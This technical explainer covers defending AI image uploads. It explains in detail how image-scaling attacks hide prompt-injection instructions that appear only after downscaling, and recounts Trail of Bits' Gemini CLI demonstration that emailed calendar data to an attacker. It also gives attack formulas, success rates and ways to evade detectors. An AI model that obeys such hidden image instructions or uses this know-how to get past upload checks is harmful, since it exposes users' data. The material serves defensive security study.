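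A white background can also ruin harmless images, making a white logo meant for dark pages disappear. A reply to githubusersel in *What is impact on the image embedding result* concedes that the right background depends on the image, though white is probably the better guess on average. A service could let the user switch to a dark background when the preview looks blank.

### Does the new file contain only what people can see?

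It is tempting to conclude that a file rebuilt from pixels can't contain hidden content. The argument has three premises:

1. The new file contains nothing except the pixels of the canonical image.
2. The person, the model and every tool receive those same pixels.
3. A person can see everything that the pixels contain.

A careful rebuild makes the first premise true, and the service can verify it by listing the parts of the new file.

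The second depends on the rest of the system, and it fails if the expense tool opens the original upload or the model's software shrinks the clean file again. Trail of Bits found that Google's Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture while the model received a smaller one in which hidden instructions appeared. Those instructions are already in the full-size pixels as a fine pattern, so a lossless rebuild preserves them.

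The third premise is false. Lossless re-encoding would exactly copy faint text like that in Brave's screenshot attack, and would also preserve an adversarial perturbation and most steganography (data hidden inside a file). Someone could change the last binary digit of every colour value in the receipt photo without visibly altering it. The photo has nine million colour values, enough to hide about 1.1 MB. A model is unlikely to decode data stored this way, but a program designed to extract it could.

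The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, after a lossless rebuild, any hidden content in the file must be in the pixels. This still helps because later checks have only one plain format to examine.

### What the rebuild costs

A lossless file can be too large to send to the model. Anthropic limits an image to 10 MB after base64 encoding, which adds about a third, so the file itself can be at most about 7.5 MB. A 12-megapixel phone photo contains 36 MB of pixel data, and PNG seldom compresses a photograph to a fifth of that. The service will usually have to shrink such a photo or use lossy compression.

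Converting to sRGB also discards the most vivid colours that newer phones and cameras record. This hardly matters for a receipt, but it matters to a print shop matching a brand colour.

The loss is more serious in medicine and science. CT scans commonly have 4,096 brightness levels and an 8-bit image has 256, so a straightforward conversion merges every 16 levels into one. Grey and white matter in the brain often differ by only about ten levels, so the distinction could disappear. Medical files also record the distance between pixels, which is needed to measure a tumour. A hospital should use software built for these files and keep the original values. Anthropic says Claude isn't designed to interpret CT or MRI scans in any case.

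Some tasks need the metadata. An expense assistant may compare the date of a photo with the date on the receipt, and an insurer may want to know where someone photographed a damaged car.

Rebuilding also destroys signed provenance records. The best-known standard for these records comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. Each record lists which camera or AI system produced an image and how people edited it, and has a digital signature that makes changes to the record detectable. The signed record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An old record copied into the rebuilt file would fail its check because the new contents produce a different hash.

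### The law on removing provenance

California restricts this kind of removal from January 1, 2027. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*, a large online platform must not "knowingly strip" provenance data or digital signatures that follow widely adopted standards, as far as technically feasible. The platform must also detect such data and let users inspect it. The rule comes from AB 853, enacted in October 2025. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

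The rule covers large social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and search engines, so it doesn't apply to a company's internal expense assistant. A social network that rebuilds every upload before publishing it would have trouble complying. It has a much better case if it publishes the original record with the picture and uses the stripped copy only as model input, although the section doesn't mention temporary copies.

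The European Union regulates mainly the companies that make or use generative AI. Article 50 of its AI Act requires AI providers to add marks that software can detect to generated content, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It doesn't directly forbid a service that only receives an image from removing the marks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date these duties began to apply and describes the code as voluntary. Jones Day nevertheless expects the code to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

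According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code asks AI providers to write terms of use that ban removing marks, but only encourages online platforms to preserve the marks. A business that strips the marks from images it generates before publishing them could therefore break its contract with the provider, even where no law forbids the stripping.

### Keeping the original apart

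A service can avoid most of these losses by storing the original separately and sending only the rebuilt copy to the model. Auditors, courts and provenance checkers can then use the original. The model's tools should have no access to it, since a tool that opens the original could give the model everything the rebuild removed. The original may also reveal where someone lives, so the service needs to limit how long it keeps the file.

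If a task needs metadata, a small isolated program can extract the required fields and pass them to the model as labelled data, separate from the image. For the receipt, the model might get "photo date: 2026-11-30". The program should parse the date into a year, month and day and reject anything else, so a sentence in the date field never reaches the model. It should accept coordinates only as two numbers within the valid range. For provenance, the service can check the signature on the original and pass on one of a few fixed results, such as "valid", "invalid" or "absent", along with the signer's name from the service's own list.

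Captions are harder because they are free text. Labelling a caption as coming from the file tells the model where the words originated, but the model may still follow an instruction in them. An expense assistant can do without captions, but a photo archive needs them, so it has to show them to the person responsible and treat them as untrusted text.

A labelled field can still be false. Anyone can change the date in a photo before uploading it, so the expense assistant can treat a mismatch with the receipt as a reason to ask questions, but a match is very weak evidence that the date is genuine.

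## Why shrinking an image can change what it says

A lossless rebuild removes everything from the file except the pixels. Most AI services then change those pixels by shrinking large pictures. An ordinary photograph looks much the same afterwards. But someone who knows how a service shrinks images can make one that looks like a harmless photo to a person at full size but contains written instructions in the smaller version the model reads.

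### How software shrinks a picture

Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of some pixels of the large one:

new pixel = w₁ × source₁ + w₂ × source₂ + …

The weights add up to 1. Two numbers determine which source pixels the software uses. The scaling ratio, β, is the source image's width (or height) divided by the target's, which is also the distance in source pixels between neighbouring sampling points. The kernel width, σ, is the number of source pixels along one axis that the software combines at each sampling point.

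Nearest-neighbour resampling copies the single closest pixel, so its kernel width σ is 1. Bilinear resampling normally combines four pixels, two along each axis, and gives more weight to the closer ones. Bicubic resampling combines sixteen, four along each axis. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel in the block that the new pixel replaces, so σ equals the scaling ratio.

If the scaling ratio β is larger than the kernel width σ, the software skips the pixels between the groups it combines. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a row of nine pixels and a bilinear kernel. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels. The second is a copy of the seventh, because the sampling point falls exactly on it. The other six source pixels can be any colour without affecting the result.

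### Aliasing

These gaps are harmless in a photo of a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, but they cause trouble when a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Trail of Bits compares the problem to a patterned ribbon moving past someone who grabs samples at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the person grabs samples, the samples form a different pattern. Engineers call this aliasing, and it is also why a finely striped shirt can shimmer on television.

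According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, software needs at least two samples per repetition to capture a repeating pattern reliably. If it shrinks an image from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels a side by copying every fourth pixel, it can reproduce stripes that repeat every eight source pixels or more, but finer stripes may turn into a different pattern.

In an extreme case, shrinking can turn a nearly white image solid black. Imagine a white 4,000-by-4,000-pixel image divided into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, with one black pixel in the same position in each block. Its average brightness is 15/16, or about 0.94, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a person viewing it from a normal distance sees something close to white. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies one pixel from each block. If it copies the black one every time, the small image is solid black. Area averaging would produce 0.94 everywhere,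 which is roughly what the person saw.

By setting the chosen pixels to different shades, an attacker can make the small version show any 1,000-by-1,000 picture, while 15 of every 16 pixels in the large one stay white. Quiring and colleagues therefore describe image-scaling attacks as targeted aliasing.

### How many pixels count

Quiring and colleagues also derived an upper bound on r, the share of source pixels that can influence the small image:

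r ≤ (σh × σv) / (βh × βv)

The letters h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. When an image shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels a side, both ratios are 4. Nearest-neighbour resampling uses at most 1/16 of the pixels, or one million out of 16 million. A bilinear kernel with a fixed width of 2 uses at most 4/16, or a quarter.

Some software widens the kernel as the ratio grows. Pillow's bilinear kernel has a width of 2β, which is 8 here, so the formula gives 64/16, or 4. The kernels overlap, so every source pixel counts, and the 4 is the average number of output pixels each one counts towards, rather than a share.

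| Method | Kernel width σ | Largest share used, 4,000 to 1,000 pixels | Largest share used, 9,000 to 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/81 |
| Bilinear, fixed kernel | 2 | 1/4 | about 1/20 |
| Bicubic, fixed kernel | 4 | all | about 1/5 |
| Bilinear, widening kernel | 2β | all | all |
| Area averaging | β | all | all |

The last column shows why large uploads help an attacker. With a fixed kernel, the share of pixels used falls with the square of the ratio, and an attacker can raise the ratio by uploading a larger image, up to the service's pixel limit. The receipt gives an attacker much less room because its ratio on Anthropic's standard tier is only about 1.6, so even nearest-neighbour resampling would use 40% of the pixels. OpenAI's "low" setting raises the ratio to 3.9 and would cut that share to about 7%.

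The same resampling method, such as bilinear, can give very different protection depending on the library. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed-width kernels for bilinear and bicubic resampling, while Pillow widened its kernels for every method except nearest-neighbour.

The bound also counts pixels but ignores their weights. In a fourfold reduction, a fixed bicubic kernel uses all sixteen pixels of each block, but the middle four usually contribute more than the final value, and the outer twelve together subtract a little from it. Trail of Bits attacked bicubic resampling by changing the pixels with the largest weights. An entry of "all" in the table is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient.

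### The attacker's two aims

The attacker starts with an innocent picture S, at full size, and a target picture T, at the size the model will receive. The altered large picture has to shrink to something very close to T. It also has to keep looking like S, because otherwise the attacker could simply upload T. If Δ stands for the changes to the pixels of S, the problem is to

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

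The expression on the left adds up the squares of all the changes. The condition on the right limits the largest error at any pixel of the small image to a tolerance ε. Each altered pixel must also stay within the range that the file format can store.

The formula shows why gaps between samples help the attacker. Changing a pixel that the software ignores increases the total on the left without helping to meet the condition on the right, so the best solution leaves that pixel alone. If only a few pixels count, the attacker makes large changes to those few, which a person may not notice. But the changes have to spread across the whole picture when every pixel counts, and the target starts to show through.

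Quiring and colleagues tested both aims separately. They made attack images from 600 photographs at shrinking ratios between 2 and 10, and checked whether an image classifier put the shrunken version in the target's category. It almost always did, whichever library shrank the image. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method, for which some pairs of pictures had no solution.

They then asked 36 people which of three kinds of object they could find in the large attack images. An attack succeeded only if the person chose the innocent object and nothing else. At ratios above 5, most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow fooled the participants. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the attacker could still control the small image, but the participants always found the target in the large one.

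The test may underestimate the danger to AI assistants. Its participants knew they were looking for objects, while an employee uploading a receipt isn't looking for a second picture. The attacks in the test also had to hide an entire photograph. Hidden text only has to stand out from its immediate background once the image is shrunk, so an attacker has more freedom in choosing pixel values.

### From image classifiers to AI assistants

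*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack when most image-recognition models accepted only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so developers had to resize almost every image. One attack image, 672 pixels wide and 224 high, looked like a sheep to people. Shrinking it to a third of its width produced a picture of a wolf, which a sample program classified as a white wolf. Baidu's commercial service labelled another sheep picture "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence.

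In a larger test, Xiao and colleagues altered 935 photographs of things other than sheep so that each would shrink to a picture of a sheep. The services run by Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for all 935. Microsoft Azure's results were less clear-cut. The same method can also be used to hide a banned picture from an automatic filter, since the picture people see may shrink to a harmless one before it reaches the filter.

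None of this required knowledge of the model, because the image changes before the model receives it. The attacker does need to know the target size and the resampling method, but hiding them is a poor defence. Xiao and colleagues calculated that 150 test images would cover 100 possible sizes and six common methods, and that the search would take a few minutes. They could not explain why some methods resisted their attack. A year later, Quiring and colleagues showed that the resistance depends on the scaling ratio and the kernel width.

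A tampered image could make a classifier of that period give a wrong label. By August 2025, when Trail of Bits published its demonstrations, a model could read a sentence in the shrunken image and act on it. The attacks worked on Gemini CLI (Google's program for using Gemini from a text terminal), Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Gemini's web interface and API, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* noted that the underlying technique was not new.

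Trail of Bits first had to identify how each product shrank images, so it submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles and examined the distortions. It also released Anamorpher, a tool that other researchers can use to create and study such images. Its demonstrations show that these products were vulnerable, but it gave no success rates for the attacks. Later that year, in a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Trail of Bits extended the idea to other kinds of preprocessing, including changes to audio.

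### What automatic approval added

In the most serious demonstration, Trail of Bits stole calendar data through Gemini CLI. The company had used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, to connect the program to Zapier, a service that lets software act in thousands of other apps. A user uploaded an apparently harmless image. Shrinking it revealed instructions, but Gemini CLI had no preview of the smaller version, so the user couldn't see them. The model then made tool calls that had Zapier email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

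Gemini CLI can ask the user to confirm each tool call, but Zapier's default configuration at the time turned those confirmations off by setting an option called "trust" to true. With confirmations on, a user who had asked only about a picture would have had a chance to stop the email containing calendar data, though some people approve such requests without reading them. The theft depended on this setting, which is unrelated to images, as well as on the instruction supplied by the image.

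Gemini CLI's "trust" setting is false by default, and Google's documentation advises users to enable it only for servers they completely control. Few users have that control over a server that belongs to Zapier. Zapier's current setup command for Gemini CLI omits the option, so confirmations stay on. Users can still restore the old behaviour without editing a configuration file by choosing to always allow the server in the confirmation prompt.

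### Shapes that emerge when detail averages away

Shrinking can also reveal text when the software uses every pixel. For example, large letters that are slightly darker than the foliage around them are hard to pick out at full size among the light and dark specks of the leaves. When the software averages groups of pixels, the specks largely cancel out, but the letters stay darker than their surroundings because the darkening covers whole strokes.

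As a rough example, suppose the background has an average brightness of 0.55 and the letters 0.45, and the texture makes each pixel randomly 0.4 lighter or darker. The 0.1 difference between letters and background is much smaller than this variation. If the pixels vary independently, averaging square blocks β pixels wide divides the variation by β. A ratio of 8 reduces it to 0.05 but leaves the 0.1 difference unchanged, so the letters become readable.

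This differs from aliasing, although both produce text that appears only in the small version. An aliasing attack depends on a few pixels in exact positions, so a different target size or resizing method can ruin it, while coarse letters should survive many sizes and methods. A person may be able to tell them apart by stepping back from the screen or squinting, which blurs fine detail. Coarse letters may then become readable, but the sparse pixels of an aliasing attack barely affect the blurred image. Area averaging counters aliasing, but it helps reveal coarse letters because it also blurs fine detail.

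Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the coarse kind in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to build letter shapes into textured scenes such as woven fabric, foliage and reptile scales. They combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 images, each 512 by 512 pixels. They asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash) to describe each image and any text in it, first at full size and then after shrinking. Another model compared the descriptions with the hidden text.

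An attack counted as a success only if the model recovered the text from the smaller version but not at 512 pixels. At 64 pixels a side, the average success rate was 58.75%, ranging from 54.33% for Gemini-3-Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Zhao and colleagues finished the images before showing them to any of these models, so they did not tune the images to the models' answers. The next table compares their results at four sizes with the rough calculation above.

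| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio | Texture left in the example (letters differ by 0.10) | Average success in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 0.05 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 0.10 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 5.60% |

The averaging explanation predicts this fall in success. The fall is also reassuring, because 64 pixels is far below the sizes that current services use. Even OpenAI's "low" setting allows 512 pixels. Some of the 5.60% at 336 pixels may be chance, since a model can miss faint text in one attempt and read it in another.

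But all the originals were 512 pixels wide, so the target size and the scaling ratio changed together. Shrinking a 4,096-pixel image to 512 pixels also gives a ratio of 8, but leaves far more pixels for the letters. The study's low figures at 224 and 336 pixels are therefore weak evidence about large uploads.

The success rates also measure only whether models could read the text, not whether people could. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the text is invisible to a person. Some of the successes may therefore involve text that isn't hidden, because an attentive user would notice it at full size.

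### Why another study reports 87 to 91%

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report much higher success rates for an attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program makes small random changes to a large image, submits it, measures how the model's answer changes, and uses that feedback to adjust the image, for up to 50 rounds. One search method succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and another in 91. Zhao and colleagues' attack used no feedback from the models they tested, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap.

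The image sizes also differ. Zeeshan and Satti used 20 images and give 4,368 by 4,368 pixels as an example size, about 73 times as many pixels as in each of Zhao and colleagues' images. Zeeshan and Satti don't state the size after shrinking, so nobody can calculate the scaling ratio or place their result in the table above.

Zeeshan and Satti also define success more loosely than Zhao and colleagues, who required a model to recover particular words from the small image after missing them in the large one. Zeeshan and Satti's measure includes unintended classifications and responses. Their search starts from random noise and rewards changes in the model's output, whether or not any words appear. Some of the successes could therefore be adversarial perturbations that survived the shrinking, with no readable instruction in either image.

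Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but did not test this on people. Their figures imply a typical change of about 18 to 22 levels per colour value on a scale of 255, which might be visible on the blank paper of a receipt. The paper's summary gives a different success rate, 84.5%. It also reports that the faster search method averaged 23.4 rounds but only about 12.5 queries per trial, although each round should query the model once. The study makes it plausible that feedback helps an attacker, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would read and obey a hidden instruction.

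### From reading to acting

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether hidden text changed what web agents did. Each agent, a model that operates a browser, visited pages that contained an attack image, ordinary controls and some controls belonging to the attacker. The agent based on Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% in the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33%. For GPT-4o, reports rose from 12.67% to 30.33%, and harmful actions from 1.67% to 3.67%.

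With 300 cases, those percentages amount to 12 harmful actions instead of 7 for Gemini-3-Flash, and 11 instead of 5 for GPT-4o. Differences that small could be chance. The agents mostly read the instruction without acting on it, or didn't read it, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim reliable control over them. But an attacker can send more than one image, and if 4% held in practice, 100 such images reaching an agent would lead to about four harmful actions on average.

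## Rules for resizing: refuse, average, repair, compare or preview

The simplest rule is to refuse any upload that the model's provider would have to shrink, so that resizing can't change the image's content. For a secure system, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not downscaling at all. A service that follows this advice has to know the provider's size limits, which vary with the company, the model and sometimes a single setting.

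### The size limits of current models

Anthropic publishes an exact resizing rule. On its high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models, an image may measure at most 2,576 pixels on each side and need at most 4,784 patches. On the standard tier, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. Developers easily overlook the patch limit, but it usually applies first. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch (DPI) measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, which is within the standard tier's pixel limit. But the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so Anthropic's software shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels.

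The next table applies the published rules to a 12-megapixel phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels.

| Model and setting | Limits | Photo after shrinking | Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 pixels a side; 4,784 patches | 2,212 × 1,659 | 1.8 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,568 pixels a side; 1,568 patches | 1,269 × 952 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default or "original" | 65,535 pixels a side; refuses above 30,000 patches | unchanged | 1 |
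| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 65,535 pixels a side; 2,500 patches | about 1,830 × 1,370 | about 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 pixels a side | 512 × 384 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 4, default | 1,120 tokens | not stated | not stated |

The names of the settings can mislead. OpenAI also offers "original" for the older GPT-5.5, but with a limit of 10,000 patches. The phone photo needs 11,750, so "original" shrinks it slightly. Google lets developers choose between 280 and 2,240 tokens for each image, but its guide doesn't convert tokens into pixels, so a service can't use it to work out which uploads Gemini would take at full size.

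By default, Anthropic shrinks oversized images without notice and rejects any with a side longer than 8,000 pixels. If a developer marks an image with the setting "oversized_image": "error", Anthropic instead rejects the request when it would have to shrink that image, and the error message gives the largest size that fits. Anthropic offers the setting mainly to keep coordinates accurate, since a model that clicks on buttons will miss them if its picture is a different size from the screen. The setting is just as useful for security because it guarantees that Anthropic won't resize the image after the service has done so.

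The setting doesn't cover PDFs, whose pages Anthropic turns into images at dimensions developers don't control. A service that accepts PDFs can render the pages itself, in isolation, and send them as marked images.

### A second resize after a careful first one

OpenAI's refusal limit of 30,000 patches allows a square image of up to 5,536 pixels a side. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000-by-6,000-pixel image, which needs 35,344 patches. GPT-5.6 rejects this image at "original" detail but accepts it at "high" detail, after OpenAI shrinks it to 2,500 patches, or 1,600 pixels a side.

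Suppose a service uses "high" detail and shrinks any image larger than 6,000 pixels a side by a safe method. An attacker uploads an image of exactly 6,000 by 6,000 pixels. The image is within the limit, so the service passes it on unchanged, and OpenAI then shrinks it by a ratio of 3.75. If OpenAI used a fixed bilinear kernel, at most 28% of the pixels would affect the result. OpenAI's guide doesn't name the method, but an attacker can identify it with test images. Any preview the service made would show the 6,000-pixel version.

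Changing models can create the same gap. Anthropic warns that switching to a model on another tier can quietly bring resizing back. Its error setting checks the limits of every model named in a request. OpenAI's default setting means "high" for GPT-5.4 and "original" for later models, so the same request can produce a differently sized image after an upgrade.

Checking tools may resize images too. Google Cloud's text-recognition service shrinks any image above 75 million pixels, according to *Supported image formats and dimensions*. A 9,000 by 9,000 image has 81 million pixels, which is above that threshold but under Pillow's default limit, so the text checker would read a shrunken copy while other software might use the original. A service can avoid all of these cases by resizing the image to its final size itself and giving that same copy to the checker, the person and the model.

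Refusal is the least convenient rule for users. The phone photo in the table exceeds the limits of both Claude tiers, so a strict rule would reject most pictures straight from a phone. An app can shrink the photo before uploading it and show the user the result, but the server must still enforce the limit because an attacker can bypass the app. Choosing a model that accepts larger images avoids the rejections but costs more. With OpenAI's multiplier of 1.2 tokens per patch, GPT-6 Astra uses 14,100 tokens for the photo at full size and 231 at the "low" setting. Strict refusal is better suited to a company whose scanners produce pages of a known size than to a public chat assistant.

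### Averaging every pixel

A service that has to shrink images should use a method that leaves no pixel out. Quiring and colleagues describe the ideal as a method that weighs every source pixel equally. Area averaging does this, and all three libraries they examined offer it. None used it by default in the versions they read, so programmers have to select it.

Bilinear resampling, the usual default, can give less protection than its kernel width suggests. Quiring, Müller and Rieck point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect copy single pixels when the scaling ratio is an odd whole number, because every sampling point then falls on the centre of a pixel. An attacker can set this ratio by choosing the size of the upload.

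In 2020 Quiring and colleagues tried to defeat area averaging with two attacks designed for it. One made small changes to all the pixels in each block until the block had the desired average. The other turned pixels fully black or white, one at a time, until the average was right. Both produced the attacker's picture in the small image every time, but neither could hide it in the large one. The second attack had to change about half the pixels in most images, and at least 28% in the best cases.

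Quiring and colleagues measured the damage as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares an altered image with the original:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Higher values mean closer images. Anything above 25 decibels, or a typical error of less than about 14 levels out of 255, counted as a strong match. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels, or typical errors of about 95 and 118 levels. When the attacker could pick the most suitable innocent picture for each target, the averages rose to 16 and 12 decibels, but the target remained visible in every image.

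Pillow's widening kernels also resisted attacks. For scaling ratios between 4 and 5, Quiring and colleagues let the attacker change two pixels per kernel by a large amount and the rest by at most 10 levels, to make the attack harder to notice. Only one attack in 240 worked, and it left obvious traces.

Averaging is slower than copying pixels, and it blurs detail. It also dilutes the attacker's pixels without removing them, so a tampered photo still has faint marks after resizing. In the 2020 tests, those marks no longer made the classifier give the attacker's label, but they sometimes stopped it from recognising the original picture.

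Another weakness of most software is that it averages stored pixel values, which aren't proportional to light, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Equal areas of black and white together give off as much light as a uniform grey with a stored value of 0.730. Averaging the stored values gives 0.500 instead, a grey that emits only 21.8% as much light as white.

In principle, that difference can hide text from a person. Letters filled with a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels would, from a normal viewing distance, blend into a plain background with a stored value of 0.73. After ordinary area averaging, the letters would have a value of 0.5 and stand out as dark text. Someone who zoomed in would see the checkerboard, and this example is only arithmetic, but it shows that counting every pixel equally doesn't guarantee that the small image matches what a person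 saw. A careful service can convert stored values to amounts of light before averaging, then convert back, which takes some extra computation.

### Repairing the pixels that count

Quiring and colleagues' other defence keeps the vulnerable resampling method but repairs its input first. Because the defender knows the upload's size, the target size and the method, the defender can list exactly which source pixels will count. Those are the pixels an attacker has to change, so the defender replaces them using their neighbours:

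1. Find every source pixel that the resampling method will use.
2. Draw a window around each one, twice the scaling ratio in width and height.
3. Leave out all the pixels in the window that the method will use, since an attacker may have altered them too.
4. Replace the central pixel with the median of the rest, meaning the middle value when they are in order.
5. Shrink the repaired image as usual.

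The nearly white 4,000-pixel image described earlier turns black when nearest-neighbour resampling copies one black pixel from every 4-by-4 block. Each filter window is 8 by 8 pixels and contains four of these black pixels. The filter leaves them out and takes the median of the other 60, which are white, so the small image comes out white.

Quiring and colleagues tested this selective median filter with VGG19, an image classifier from 2014 that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. They used 600 image pairs, 120 in each of five ranges of scaling ratio. The filter stopped every attack that had previously worked, and the classifier recognised the innocent picture in 99.6 to 100% of those cases. On ordinary photos, the filter kept 98.9 to 99.6% of the classifier's predictions. A faster version, which copies a random neighbouring pixel instead of calculating a median, kept only 89 to 98%.

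An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change roughly half the pixels in a window to control their middle value. In Quiring and colleagues' tests, such attacks began to fool the classifier only when they could alter 40% of the pixels in each window, but altering even 20% left clear marks. Their 36 participants spotted the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases, and in the few others the image was so distorted that people had trouble recognising anything in it.

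These are strong results for photographs, but the filter looks like a poor choice for receipts. When the service shrinks an image by a ratio of 4, a printed stroke 3 pixels wide on white paper fills at most 24 of the 64 pixels in a window. That is less than half, so the median is white and the filter erases the stroke. Area averaging would keep it as a grey line. The classification tests couldn't reveal this problem because a sheep is still recognisable without its thinnest lines.

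The filter also requires the final size and resizing method, so it can't protect against a resize that the provider doesn't disclose. Its running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but the filter still ran almost ten times as fast as the classifier.

### Detecting a change between sizes

Averaging and repair can stop an attack without anyone knowing it took place. A detector compares versions of an image and flags the image if it seems suspicious, so the service can refuse the file and investigate the sender.

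Quiring and colleagues' 2023 tests covered two kinds of detector. The first relies on the regular spacing of the pixels an attacker has to change. A Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, turns this spacing into sharp peaks whose positions the defender can calculate. If an image shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels a side, the peaks appear 1,000 and 2,000 steps from the centre of the transform. The second kind compares the original with either a copy that has been shrunk and enlarged again or one repaired by the median filter. This processing changes an ordinary photo little but turns an attack image into a different picture.

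For each resampling method, the tests used 585 attack images and 585 ordinary photos, with each detector set to flag about 1% of the ordinary photos. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best detector of the first kind was right 100% of the time and the best of the second kind 99.8%.

Smaller changes were harder to catch. When the attack added only a 225-pixel square to the shrunken image, the best wave-based detector was right 89.8% of the time. Half of the test images were harmless and the detector passed nearly all of those, so it caught only about 81% of the attacks. Detectors that compared the picture patch by patch were right about 76% of the time, and most other methods did no better than guessing.

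The ranking reversed when the attacker knew about the detector. An attacker could cut one wave-based detector's accuracy on whole-picture attacks from 100% to 62% by adding false peaks to the transform, while 99% of the attacks still worked. Reducing the telltale waves to a fifth of their strength cut another detector's accuracy on small changes from 87% to 48.5% and barely affected the attack. Shrinking and enlarging the image should be much harder to evade, because enlargement uses every pixel of the small image and so preserves whatever appeared there. Quiring and colleagues inferred this from the libraries' code rather than from testing such an attack. They also acknowledge that an attacker might get past the patch-by-patch detectors by spreading a small change over several patches.

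They recommend using both kinds of detector together, alongside robust resampling. That is sensible, since a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1,000 harmless pictures a day at a service that receives 100,000. Some ordinary objects, such as a car's radiator grille, also cause peaks. Refusing all flagged uploads would annoy many people, but logging and safely resampling them would not.

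### ScaleGuard and text that averaging reveals

These detectors look for the traces of aliasing. Shrinking an image can also reveal coarse letters by averaging away its texture. These letters don't depend on regularly spaced pixels, so Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, which compares the text in different versions of an image. It reads one version at 512 pixels a side and nine smaller ones, made by shrinking the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with three resampling methods each. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small versions but is missing from the large one.

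Zhao and colleagues set its thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested it on 70 of each. They also tried five general treatments on 100 attack images. The attacks targeted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

| Defence | Images | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area resampling | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area resampling | 100 | 68% | 69% |
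| Blur | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| Random masking of parts of the image | 100 | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, after the attacker adapted | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% |

None of the general treatments made a measurable difference. The test used an ordinary median filter with a small window, not the selective filter from 2020. The selective filter would probably have failed too, because letters with strokes many pixels wide also shift the median of a larger window.

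ScaleGuard rejected 28 of the 70 attack images and reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 to 17. In the adaptive test, the attacker retrained the image generator on eight images that the detector had missed. ScaleGuard then rejected 27.5% of the attacks, down from 40%, but still cut the successes from 17 to 6 out of 40. This is a mild test because the attacker adapted only once, and a real attacker could keep retraining.

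ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test or the 40 in the second. However, a false-positive rate of up to about 4% could easily produce no rejections among 70 images. The clean images also came from the same textured scenes as the attacks. Maps and scanned forms could be harder, because a model may report words from a blurry small version that it couldn't find in the large one. The success rates also depend on how strictly one judges whether a model recovered the text. Under a stricter rule, the first result was a fall from 15.7% to 5.7%.

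A model has to read each upload ten times, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes. That might be acceptable for an expense assistant that handles a few receipts a day. A busy public service could use this method only for images that it has to shrink a lot, since the attack seldom worked when images were shrunk less.

### Why the recommendations conflict

Three positions on resampling conflict less than they seem to. Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging and call it robust. Trail of Bits warns against trying to find the least vulnerable resampling method, partly because attacks aren't limited to the three common methods. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, area averaging did nothing.

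The findings differ partly because they concern two mechanisms. Quiring and colleagues tested only aliasing attacks, which area averaging counters, while Zhao and colleagues tested coarse letters, which area averaging helps reveal. Trail of Bits describes only aliasing attacks, on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resampling, and reports none that defeats area averaging.

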